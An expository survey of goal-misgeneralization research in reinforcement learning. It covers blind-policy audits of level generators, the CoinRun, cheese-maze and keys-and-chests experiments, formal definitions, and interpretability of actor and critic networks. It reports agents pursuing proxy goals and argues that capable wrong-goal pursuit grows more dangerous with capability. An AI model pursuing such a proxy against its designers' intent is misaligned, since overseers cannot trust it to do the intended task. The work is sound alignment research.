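*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that direct a simulated household robot. When black images replaced the camera's view, no model succeeded on more than 7.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 42.1 percent for the best model with normal images. The strongest blind model still carried out 41.5 percent of the actions in a reference solution, because it could read the instructions. A benchmark that scored each correct action would therefore have given blind models substantial credit. The models were not trained on black images, and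 the single-part tasks come from only 35 templates, so a model trained blind on tasks from the same templates might do better.

Repeated attempts help separate lucky guesses from tasks that reveal their answers. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, the strongest model scored 53.6 percent with the images or other media and 6.6 percent without them. Over three blind attempts, it passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once but only four every time. If all 67 had been coin flips, it would have passed about ten of them every time by luck, so there is little sign of a leak. An auditor can test a level generator the same way, by running a blind policy several times on each seed and checking what the levels it always solves have in common.

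### Which baselines to run, and when to stop a release

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests:

1. Run agents that need no training on a few thousand fresh levels. One does nothing, one acts at random, and others repeat a single action. Stop the release if any of them succeeds on levels that are supposed to require skill, and fix those levels or the reward.
2. Train a blind policy with a constant input, then one that also knows the time step. Use at least two algorithms, several runs of each, and as much training as an ordinary agent gets. Test the policies on fresh levels and group the results by level size. If they clearly beat random play on large levels as well as small ones, hold the release until someone has found the feature responsible and either randomized it or shown that the task requires it.
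3. Train an agent with the rewarded object hidden, along with any other cue to its position. If it scores as well as an ordinary agent, allowing for variation between runs, the generator gives agents no reason to look for the object. Stop the release if the generator is meant to teach them to do so.
4. Train one agent on the score display alone and another with the background hidden. If the display alone earns much more than a constant input, remove it from the observation before release. If hiding the background raises the score on new levels, vary the background more.

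Cobbe and colleagues estimate that one training run on an easy Procgen game takes about 3 GPU-hours. The last three steps involve five kinds of masked agent, each trained three times with each of two algorithms. This would take about 90 GPU-hours per game, assuming that both algorithms need the same GPU time.

The share of an ordinary agent's improvement over random play that is available without looking at the level is (B − U) / (S − U), where U is the score of random play, B that of the best blind policy and S that of the ordinary agent. If these scores are 2, 5 and 9, the share is 3/7, or 43 percent. There is no natural cut-off above which the share is too high. Developers who release a generator despite its regularities should publish all three scores so that users can judge later results against them.

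## Moving the reward to see what the agent pursues

Blind policies show how much reward an agent can get from a generator's regularities alone, but not what a sighted agent has learned. A sighted agent might look for the coin even though running right would be enough. An experimenter can test this by training an agent on the ordinary generator, then moving the rewarded object and recording where the agent goes.

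### From forum posts to CoinRun

The idea began on an internet forum for AI alignment research. In a 2019 post, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent where several simple objectives would explain its reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives lead to different behaviour. He later sketched a maze with a green arrow at the exit. In the test, the arrow would be somewhere else, and the agent would have to go either to the arrow or to the old exit. Hubinger wanted a fairly natural environment, warning that the result would be trivial if the experimenter built two goals to coincide. Also in 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game of keys and chests, described below.

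A team that met through the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, carried out versions of both proposals. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used Hubinger's term and called the result an "objective robustness" failure. Langosco and colleagues renamed it goal misgeneralization and added a formal definition in the version they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2022. Using CoinRun largely addressed Hubinger's worry about triviality, since OpenAI had published the game as a test of generalization.

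### Counting coins, deaths and misses

Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 GPU-hours per run. They then generated new levels and put the coin at a random place that the player could reach. The relevant outcomes were that the agent took the coin, died or got stuck, or passed the coin and reached the end of the level.

Deaths and misses need separate counts because they point to different faults. If an agent falls into a pit, we can't tell which goal it would have followed, whereas running past the coin shows this. The team's agent usually ran past the coin, though it sometimes hit it by accident. When the team tested an agent that other researchers had trained and published, it also ran past the coin.

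A raw success rate is a misleading measure of how often an agent pursues the coin, because it includes coins collected by accident. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 test levels, takes the coin in 520, dies or gets stuck in 80 and runs past the coin in 400. Its success rate is 52 percent. The experimenter then makes the coin invisible, but touching it still counts. If the same agent takes the invisible coin in 500 levels, dies or gets stuck in 80 and misses it in 420, then seeing the coin helped it collect only 20 more. An agent that ignores the coin would be expected to miss it 420 times even when it is visible. This agent avoided 1 − 400/420, or about 5 percent, of those misses, while an agent that looked for coins would avoid nearly all of them.

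The score with the coin erased is the *invisible-coin baseline*. The comparison works only if the agent dies about equally often in both conditions, since an agent that dies early also misses fewer coins on the way to the end. Langosco and colleagues included this baseline in the published paper, and their default agent missed the coin slightly less often when it was visible. The coin may therefore have slightly affected the agent's path, but much too little for "get the coin" to describe its behavior well.

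In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory, which the first team's lacked. They report averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. They chose a horizontal position for the coin and dropped it until it landed on something solid. The agents trained on the default game earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Agents can easily hit a coin on the ground by accident, so without the invisible-coin baseline, some of the reward would have looked like coin-seeking. Both teams found that moving the coin in some of the training levels reduced the problem.

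### Corners, colours and keys

The AI Safety Camp team applied the same method to three modified Procgen games. The table lists them alongside CoinRun and shows the yellow-line test as published.

| Game | Constant in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin at a random place | Ran to the end of the level |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the top right corner |
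| Maze with a line | Goal is both yellow and a line | Yellow gem and red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Koch and colleagues put CoinRun and the cheese maze in one class, in which the agent follows a simple rule about its moves, such as "move right", instead of pursuing a visible object. This description fits CoinRun better than the maze, where the route to the top right corner often leads left or down for a while, so an agent with a fixed preference for certain moves would get stuck. The proxy in the maze is better described as a location, and reaching it takes some skill at finding routes.

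The yellow line experiment tests whether the agent pursues colour or shape. The line appeared at random places in training, so the agent could not predict its position, but its colour and shape always went together. In the test, the agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 82 to 94 percent. The 2021 preprint used different objects. Its agent trained on a yellow gem and, when tested with a yellow star and a red gem, went to the yellow star.

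Two details of the images confounded the published comparison. Procgen shrinks each image before the agent sees it. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this made lines invisible about half the time and gems invisible about 20 percent of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in pure colours and used 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, so that the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so neither detail was needed to produce the result.

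Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several showed no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green light, and an agent can learn to detect it through either. Another 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green one. An apparent preference for shape can therefore be a preference for one colour channel. An auditor who tests one trained agent may get a different result after retraining it with the same code.

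They also used a version of the invisible-coin baseline. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so they treated an agent that reached one object first in 80 percent of trials as fully preferring it. This correction doesn't apply to the 89 percent figure, which came from larger mazes, because it depends on maze size and layout.

In keys and chests, the agent needs a key to open a chest, and only opened chests earn reward. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent lost little by collecting every key it could find. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Koch and colleagues call collecting keys an instrumental goal, one that is useful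 only as a step towards the reward.

This is the weakest of the four demonstrations. The agent earned much less in the test than in training, but if the test levels also had fewer chests, a perfect agent would have earned less too. The agent also loses little reward by collecting a spare key, because at the team's discount of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by about 5 percent. Comparing the trained agent with two scripted ones, as Barnett had proposed, would measure the detours directly. One scripted agent would collect keys as efficiently as possible, and the other would open chests as efficiently as possible.

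The team deliberately put the regularities into the mazes and the key game, so these tests show what agents can learn from them but not how often they occur in ordinary generators. CoinRun's regularity was already in the published game, which makes it better evidence that designers leave them in by accident. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own examples were likewise built to show the failure and so provide little evidence of how common it is.

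One of their examples was not built for this purpose. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. The obstacles also varied, but during training the agent often had a partner, a scripted bot that always visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that used a wrong order, it followed that bot too and scored far below an agent that acted at random. The partner's reliability is a regularity of the generator, like the coin's position, but a table of object positions would not reveal it.

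### In what sense the agent made a mistake

Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training favoured the coin over the end of the level, so it seems unfair to say that the agent got the goal wrong. If the designers had wanted the player to reach the end and had put the coin there as decoration, running past a moved coin would be correct in the same test, and an agent that stopped for the coin would have misgeneralized.

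*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to argue that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the goal is perfectly specified, because the game rewards the agent if and only if it collects the coin. The game's code does contain that rule, but the agent sees only the rewards the rule produces on the training levels.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to single out the coin, but say this is what makes the problem hard. They compare it to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer someone's goal from their behaviour. In a fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions can be consistent with the same behaviour. The agent here has a similar problem, because many goals would explain the rewards it has received.

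The objection correctly blames the designer. "Misgeneralization" compares the agent's behaviour with what the designer intended, and in CoinRun the designer never conveyed that intention through the levels. The test is still useful because the designer needs to know which of the two goals the agent will follow. The fix has to be made in the generator.

The objection is also weaker where the agent did receive evidence against the proxy. In the game of spheres, the agent observed its most recent reward. It kept following the misleading bot even though these observations repeatedly showed that it was losing points. Its partner had always been right in training, so the agent had perhaps never needed to use that information.

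Another of the DeepMind examples provides this kind of evidence from training itself. In a grid world with apples, monsters and shields, the agent gains a point for each apple, loses one for each unshielded collision with a monster, and gets nothing for collecting shields. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. The first agent was never rewarded for collecting shields during training, but it still scored well when it collected them habitually, so the habit persisted.

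None of this predicts which goal an agent will learn when the levels allow several. Koch and colleagues suggest that a proxy has the advantage if it is simpler than the intended goal, gives more frequent feedback, or is easier to predict. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, offers a reason why simplicity might matter. A goal that takes fewer of the network's parameters to encode leaves more of them free to vary, so more of the possible networks pursue it and training is more likely to produce one of them. The post compares "go to end of level" with "pick up coin and go to end of level", so the proxy looks simpler only because the intended goal is defined to include it. In CoinRun the episode ends at the coin, so the intended goal is just "pick up coin", and it is less clear which goal is simpler for a network. The post reports no experiment. The 100 maze agents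 that differed only by seed suggest that chance also affects which goal an agent learns.

### Agents and devices

Whether an agent pursues the wrong goal depends on what counts as pursuing a goal. Koch and colleagues relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing one helps predict what it does. The network need not explicitly represent the goal.

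The published paper makes this precise with a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They compare two ways of explaining a sequence of actions. A *device* is a rule that maps what the system has just observed to an action, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* is a goal together with the behaviour that would best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes. The observer lists many possible devices and many possible goals, gives each a prior weight, and calculates how probable the observed actions are under each list as a whole. These weighted averages are the device mixture and the agent mixture. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

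P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability that the mixture gives to the observed actions.

In one grid-world example from Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moved straight to a magenta balloon, and the agent mixture gave its path about 940 times the probability that the device mixture did. The method also classified a triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that it could have reached in 36, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. It classified a triangle that moved along the walls as a device, since one short rule about turning explains everything the triangle did without assuming that it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that moved at random also received a 92 percent probability of being a device, so the label does not always indicate regular behavior.

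Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralization. It occurs if a policy earns little of the intended reward in the test environment and its behaviour there is more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The first condition excludes agents that succeed, and the second is meant to exclude agents that fail by acting aimlessly.

They tried the calculation on four kinds of script-generated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The first kind led to a goal in its usual place, and the second followed the goal when it moved. The third went to the goal's old place after the goal had moved, imitating the cheese maze. The fourth wandered at random for up to 50 steps unless it crossed a familiar route, imitating an agent that had memorized one path. The possible goals were every accessible square, plus "wherever the marked goal is". A device could detect only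 the type of square directly ahead.

The choice of lists strongly affects the result. For example, a system might walk ten steps right along a row to the far wall of an open 11-by-11 grid in which any square may be the goal. With equal weights on the goals and the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the agent mixture gives this path a probability of about 0.0008. The device mixture gives it about 0.0035, because the rule "if the way is clear, keep going" covers all ten steps. The device explanation is more than four times as probable, even if the system was in fact heading for the wall. A shorter list of possible goals makes the agent explanation more probable.

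That makes the definition awkward to apply to CoinRun. The observer would need a list of goals and, for each one, the best action at every moment of a platform game. A device that detects pits and saws ahead could probably do quite well with "run right, and jump when something is in the way". Whether the CoinRun agent fits the formal definition depends on how much the observer lets devices detect. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the definition relative in their title. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested the method only in small grid worlds.

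Shah and colleagues propose a different definition of goal misgeneralization, which also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if it performs that task well in the given setting. Goal misgeneralization requires that the model's test behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one, and that the model is *capable* of the intended one. Provisionally, they count a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little extra tuning to do it well, compared with learning it from scratch. If an agent could not have reached a coin on a high ledge, running past it is a failure of skill. To test capability directly in CoinRun, one could take an agent trained on the default game, train it briefly on levels with moved coins and see how quickly it starts to collect them.

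Their test for a goal is looser than the first because the same behaviour can be consistent with many goals. It rules out an agent that acts incompetently, but it has no device mixture to rule out one that follows a simple habit.

### Whether "goal" says more than "habit"

For an auditor, it often makes no difference whether an agent that runs past the coin is described as having the goal of reaching the end or the habit of running right. Either way, the agent has not learned from the levels to look for coins. The distinction matters more for Koch and colleagues' conclusions about risk. They argue that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas one that capably pursues the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly and becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow. Their argument applies only to an agent that finds new ways to its goal when circumstances change, which an agent with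 just a habit of running right would not do.

Moving the coin does not settle whether the CoinRun agent is heading for the far right end of the level or just moving right. Its designers describe the proxy both ways. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* notes that the two would differ in a level where the player does not start at the left edge or where the end is not on the right. An experimenter could test this by mirroring the levels, so that the player starts at the right and finishes at the left. An agent that crossed the level would be heading for the end, while one that pushed against the right-hand wall would just be moving right. However, an agent might also fail because the mirrored images are unfamiliar. Evidence from inside the network, such as how its value estimate responds to the end wall, can also help distinguish the two goals.

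The cheese maze better supports using the word "goal". The agent reached the same corner in mazes it had not seen, though the right moves differed from one maze to the next. "Go to the top right corner" predicts all those routes in a few words, while a list of reactions would have to cover every junction. But the corner was always in the same direction, so a rule such as "take the open passage that leads most nearly up and right, and back out of dead ends" might predict the routes nearly as well. Comparing the agent's routes with the shortest ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

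Brown and Young found that their maze agents made predictable choices, which is a different kind of evidence. The 24 objects in their tests included some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to reach. Agents also kept some of their old preferences after training on a second object, even for features that the second object lacked. One would expect a real preference to produce a stable ranking that carries over to new pairs, which a fixed sequence of moves could not do. But such a ranking could also come from a network that simply steers towards whatever most strongly activates its object detector. Each agent came from a single training run, and all of them used the same type of network.

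Researchers have begun to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates the question of which goal a system is optimizing from how far it can be seen as optimizing any goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe policies that behave "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal", which doesn't depend on how goal-directed the policies are. This wording is safer for an audit report because moving the reward shows how the agent behaves but not what produces the behaviour.

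## Looking inside the network for the cue it follows

In every ordinary CoinRun level, the coin sits by a tall wall at the furthest point the player can reach by running right. Moving the coin separates it from the wall and the rightward motion, but running right still leads to the wall. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these two remaining cues by examining the network itself.

The networks in these studies have two outputs, a policy computed by the *actor* and a value estimate computed by the *critic*. The training algorithm uses the value estimates to identify actions that turned out better than expected. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic. *Attribution* methods divide one of these outputs among the parts of the image, or the signals inside the network, that contributed to it.

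### Features for coins and hazards

In 2020 a team mostly from OpenAI trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about 1 level in 200. Its network has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns. Each layer consists of *channels*, each a grid of numbers that shows where a pattern occurs. The team focused on the third layer, where the patterns were easiest to recognize.

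Let A(x) be the numbers in that layer for image x, and F the function by which the rest of the network turns them into a value estimate. The attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. In words, the method scales the layer up from zero to its actual state, averages how sensitive the value estimate is to each number along the way, and multiplies by that number. The results add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), so they account for the layer's whole effect on the estimate.

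The team grouped the channels into a few features and labelled each by looking at the images that activated it most. The features included buzzsaws, coins, and enemies moving left or right. Coins usually raised the value estimate and hazards usually lowered it. The features also helped explain the agent's mistakes. In one failed level, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it drifted into the buzzsaw.

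To check the labels, the team edited the network so that later layers no longer received a given feature, then ran it on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

| Network and levels | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
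| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits are stronger evidence than the attributions because they changed what the agent did and left its other skills almost intact. But removing the buzzsaw feature caused only 39 percent as many extra buzzsaw deaths as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

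### The diversity hypothesis

The team proposed that readable features depend on variety in the training levels. For example, a network will usually develop readable features for objects if the levels vary enough in how objects are arranged, but not otherwise. To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features made sense. That share averaged 20 percent with 100 training levels, 14 percent with 1,000, 68 percent with 10,000 and 84 percent with 100,000. Success on held-out levels rose from 63 to 99 percent over the same range.

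These ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, the two researchers gave ratings of 52.5 and 8.75 percent. They could sometimes guess the size of the training set from the shape of the value curve, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

CoinRun randomizes only the layout and has just a handful of visual patterns. The network's early layers seemed mostly to have memorized colour combinations. When the team tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen feature, they got featureless clouds of colour, even after retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork. They concluded that an agent can still solve the game with simple visual shortcuts, such as recognizing a few small arrangements of pixels. Training on varied layouts therefore favoured learning to locate objects, but not learning to recognize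 a coin anywhere except beside the final wall.

### Why the coin feature gave no warning

This was the published agent that ran past moved coins in the AI Safety Camp team's test. The earlier study had found a coin feature that raised the value estimate, but nothing in the study predicted that behaviour.

One reason is that the attributions explained the critic, which does not choose the actions. Another is that the team studied ordinary levels, where the coin and the wall always appear together. They noted this difficulty when explaining why some attributions had the wrong sign. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right estimate on every ordinary level. The feature may also have depended on its surroundings.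 At one point the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent because the network misidentified a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin.

The team also edited the network to blind the agent to hazards, but did not try this with the coin. If an agent blinded to coins had still finished ordinary levels, that would have revealed the problem without anyone building a new level. An auditor can run this test on any network with a feature for the rewarded object, though the buzzsaw result shows that one edit may not blind the agent completely.

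The AI Safety Camp team then applied the same tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer raised the value estimate, and several features combined coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team considered these results somewhat inconclusive, and a commenter familiar with the original tools pointed out several complications.

There are two versions of CoinRun. The original paints two small grey squares in the top left corner of the image, whose shades show the player's horizontal and vertical speed. The Procgen version leaves them out. The agent had trained on the original, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, so they lacked the squares as well as having the coin in a different place. The missing squares could matter, since the network's coin feature also responded strongly to the horizontal speed square when the agent was running right at full speed.

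The commenter also noted that the team had used the moved-coin levels both to select the features and to calculate their effects. Selecting features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the moved-coin levels would show whether the old coin feature was still there but weaker. If it was weaker, the early layers might be detecting the coin less often, or the later layers might be giving it less weight. Labelling a feature by its strongest examples can also mislead, because coins may dominate those examples even if the feature gives them little weight.

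*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, a 2025 paper on models that simulate games, turned on the speed squares to train a CoinRun agent and collect data from it, then blacked them out in every dataset to make its evaluation fair. An auditor comparing two CoinRun results should first check whether each used the speed squares.

### A critic that values the wall and an actor that runs through it

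In the published paper, Langosco and colleagues took a more direct approach, comparing the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps showed at least as much weight on the end wall as on the coin. The maps could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat, so the paired images are better evidence.

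They then made the end wall permeable. The agent kept running right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall and fell after the agent had gone through, so an agent pursuing what its critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, with the actor moving right and the critic valuing being at the wall.

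This was another behavioural test, like moving the coin. Inspecting the critic helped by suggesting which object to change next.

The actor and critic can learn different proxies because they are trained for different tasks. The critic has to estimate a higher value when the coin is near than when it is far away, and a tall wall is an easy sign that the end of the level is close. The actor doesn't need that information, because heading right is the best policy almost everywhere in the training levels. Training never corrects the mismatch, since the episode ends at the coin and the agent never gets past the wall.

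Later work supports the idea that the actor and critic need different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained Procgen agents with either one network shared by the actor and critic or a separate network for each. The separate actor's features held 20 percent less information than the shared network's about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic's held 35 percent more. This is only indirect evidence about CoinRun's wall, because the actor and critic in Langosco and colleagues' agents shared most of their layers.

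Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an agent's average return on its training levels can exceed its return on the full level distribution:

gap ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / |L|).

Here |L| is the number of training levels, D is a constant set by the range of possible returns, and I(Z; L) is the information that the actor's features Z carry about which training level the agent is in. A feature that is the same on every level carries no such information, so a network can depend entirely on the coin's usual position without raising I(Z; L). A low value therefore suggests little memorization of individual levels, but it does not rule out reliance on generator regularities.

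### Whether the actor registers the coin at all

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an ordinary CoinRun agent ask for help on levels with moved coins. The helper was a second agent trained on such levels. When requests depended on how unsure the first agent was about its next action, it rarely asked for help when it came to the coin and asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

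To see how much better a strategy for calling the helper could do, they trained two controllers on the moved-coin levels to decide when to call it. One received the image, and the other received only the activations from the first agent's second-to-last layer. The controller with the image called the helper 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other called it 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent of the time without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

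The experiment supports the conclusion that information about the coin was hard to use from a layer close to the output. Trinh and colleagues go further and suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, but an earlier layer could still detect it, as the third layer did in the OpenAI team's agent. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from each layer in turn would show where the information disappears.

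Brown and Young observed an effect in their maze agents that may help explain why a network would neglect the coin. When an agent's second training goal shared a feature with its first, such as the same shape, the agent learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than it would have without the overlap. By analogy, a CoinRun agent that has already learned to run right gets most of the reward, so it has little to gain by learning about coins.

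### The maze agent's two targets

The results differ for the cheese maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the cheese.

To test these channels, the researchers replaced their contents with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork between the cheese and the corner changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The researchers could also often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by raising a single number out of 32,768. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably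 than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

In about 5,000 mazes where this agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three measures of distance predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for the length of the path. "Go to the top right corner" is therefore too simple a description of its behavior, and an auditor who tested only a few mazes could have concluded either that it sought the cheese or that it sought the corner.

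In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) looked at how such an agent moves when there is no cheese. In one maze, where it could go up or go left along the route to the top right corner, it gave left a probability of 96 percent. This is evidence against a simple habit of going up, but it comes from a single hand-picked maze. In another maze, their attribution map highlighted the area near the cheese while the agent set off in the opposite direction, so a highlighted object need not be the target.

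*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers usually make attribution maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. It identifies only two earlier studies that analysed such maps systematically. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares attribution maps for five kinds of CoinRun agent. However, each agent trained for only 1 million steps on 10 levels, few enough to memorize, so the maps are weak evidence about which regularities an agent learns from the full generator.

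Regularities can also limit what inspecting a network reveals about how an agent chooses its targets. A study of Heist, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, reports that the network marks places of interest with negative numbers and clears the marks as the agent collects things. Heist always generates its keys in the order blue, green, red. Someone would have to change that order to find out whether the network has a general way of choosing its next target or has just learned the order.

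Another option is to train a policy that people can read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, on a grid world where the goal and the lava never move. The tree's rules showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and it got stuck when the goal or lava moved. This kind of check is easy in a small grid world, but a tree that worked from CoinRun's 64-by-64 colour images would probably be far too large to read.

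## Varying the fixed feature and deciding how much is enough

If agents run to the end of the level because the coin is always there, the obvious fix is to move the coin in some of the training levels. CoinRun's designers changed the game in several ways but did not move the coin. Researchers outside OpenAI did, and they and others have since studied how many levels a designer has to change. The answers range from about 1 percent of the levels to nearly all of them.

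### What the designers changed

The original CoinRun paper includes a game without the fixed coin, CoinRun-Platforms. Its coins are scattered through the level, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each coin and a bonus of 9 for collecting them all. Cobbe and colleagues built it to confirm that agents overfit in other games too, and it differs from CoinRun in too many ways to isolate the effect of moving the coin. It also has a shortcut, since an agent that visits every platform will collect every coin without looking for one.

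When OpenAI brought CoinRun into Procgen, it removed the two grey squares that showed the player's speed. Cobbe and colleagues say this makes the game significantly harder, because a single frame no longer shows how fast the player is moving. They also added optional memory variants with larger levels for some of the games (they say six but list seven). In these variants, CaveFlyer and Jumper keep their dead ends, and four other games show the agent only a small patch around itself. The variants also drop what the paper calls "linearity constraints" on the layout. These changes remove some regularities, but they were meant to test memory, and the paper does not mention moving CoinRun's coin in any variant.

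The suite's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, still describes the coin as being at the far right. The suite's options let a user bring back the speed squares, replace the human-designed artwork with randomly generated images, black out the backgrounds or choose an easier set of levels. None of the options sets the coin's position, so moving it requires editing the game's code.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coins in CoinRun and published their modified games. Shah and colleagues made their own version, which places coins by a different rule. "CoinRun with moved coins" can therefore refer to different tests, whose results are not directly comparable.

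### How much variation was enough

Most of these experiments used *domain randomization*, training agents on levels sampled from one fixed, varied distribution. The designer chooses the distribution, including the share of levels that break the usual regularity. The table shows what each experiment varied and roughly how much variation agents needed to pursue the intended goal.

| Task | What varied in training | How much was enough |
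|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin at a random reachable place in some levels | 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin's horizontal position in all levels | The last 20 percent of the level |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Cheese anywhere in a region at the top right | Only a quite large region |
| Cheese in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese at a random place in some levels | About 10 percent of levels |
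| Keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Keys plentiful and chests scarce in some levels | About 10 percent of levels |
| Cheese on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese and dish in separate places in some levels | About 1 percent of levels |

The first result is the most encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, so placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of them affected about 2,000 levels. That was the smallest share they tried, and larger shares helped more. Fewer than 2 percent of levels penalized running right, because an agent that did so would still touch some of the randomly placed coins.

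In the second result, the coin moved only a short distance, but it moved in most of the levels. Shah and colleagues set its position as a percentage of the level's length, in steps of 10, so a coin in the last 20 percent was at 80, 90 or 100 percent. These three positions were equally likely, so two thirds of the levels had a coin that was not at the very end. The agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including the first 80 percent, where they had never seen one.

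In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. If every square in a 5-by-5 region is equally likely, the cheese is away from the exact corner in 96 percent of levels. Mini and colleagues studied an agent trained with a 5-by-5 region, and it still sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

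Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They built three games on 13-by-13 grids, each with one generator for ordinary levels and another that made mostly distinguishing levels. They mixed the two so that the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 percent, and added 0 and 100 percent for comparison. In the game with a dish, the cheese is on the dish in ordinary levels, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either. Agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the keys and chests game, and then played 256 distinguishing levels.

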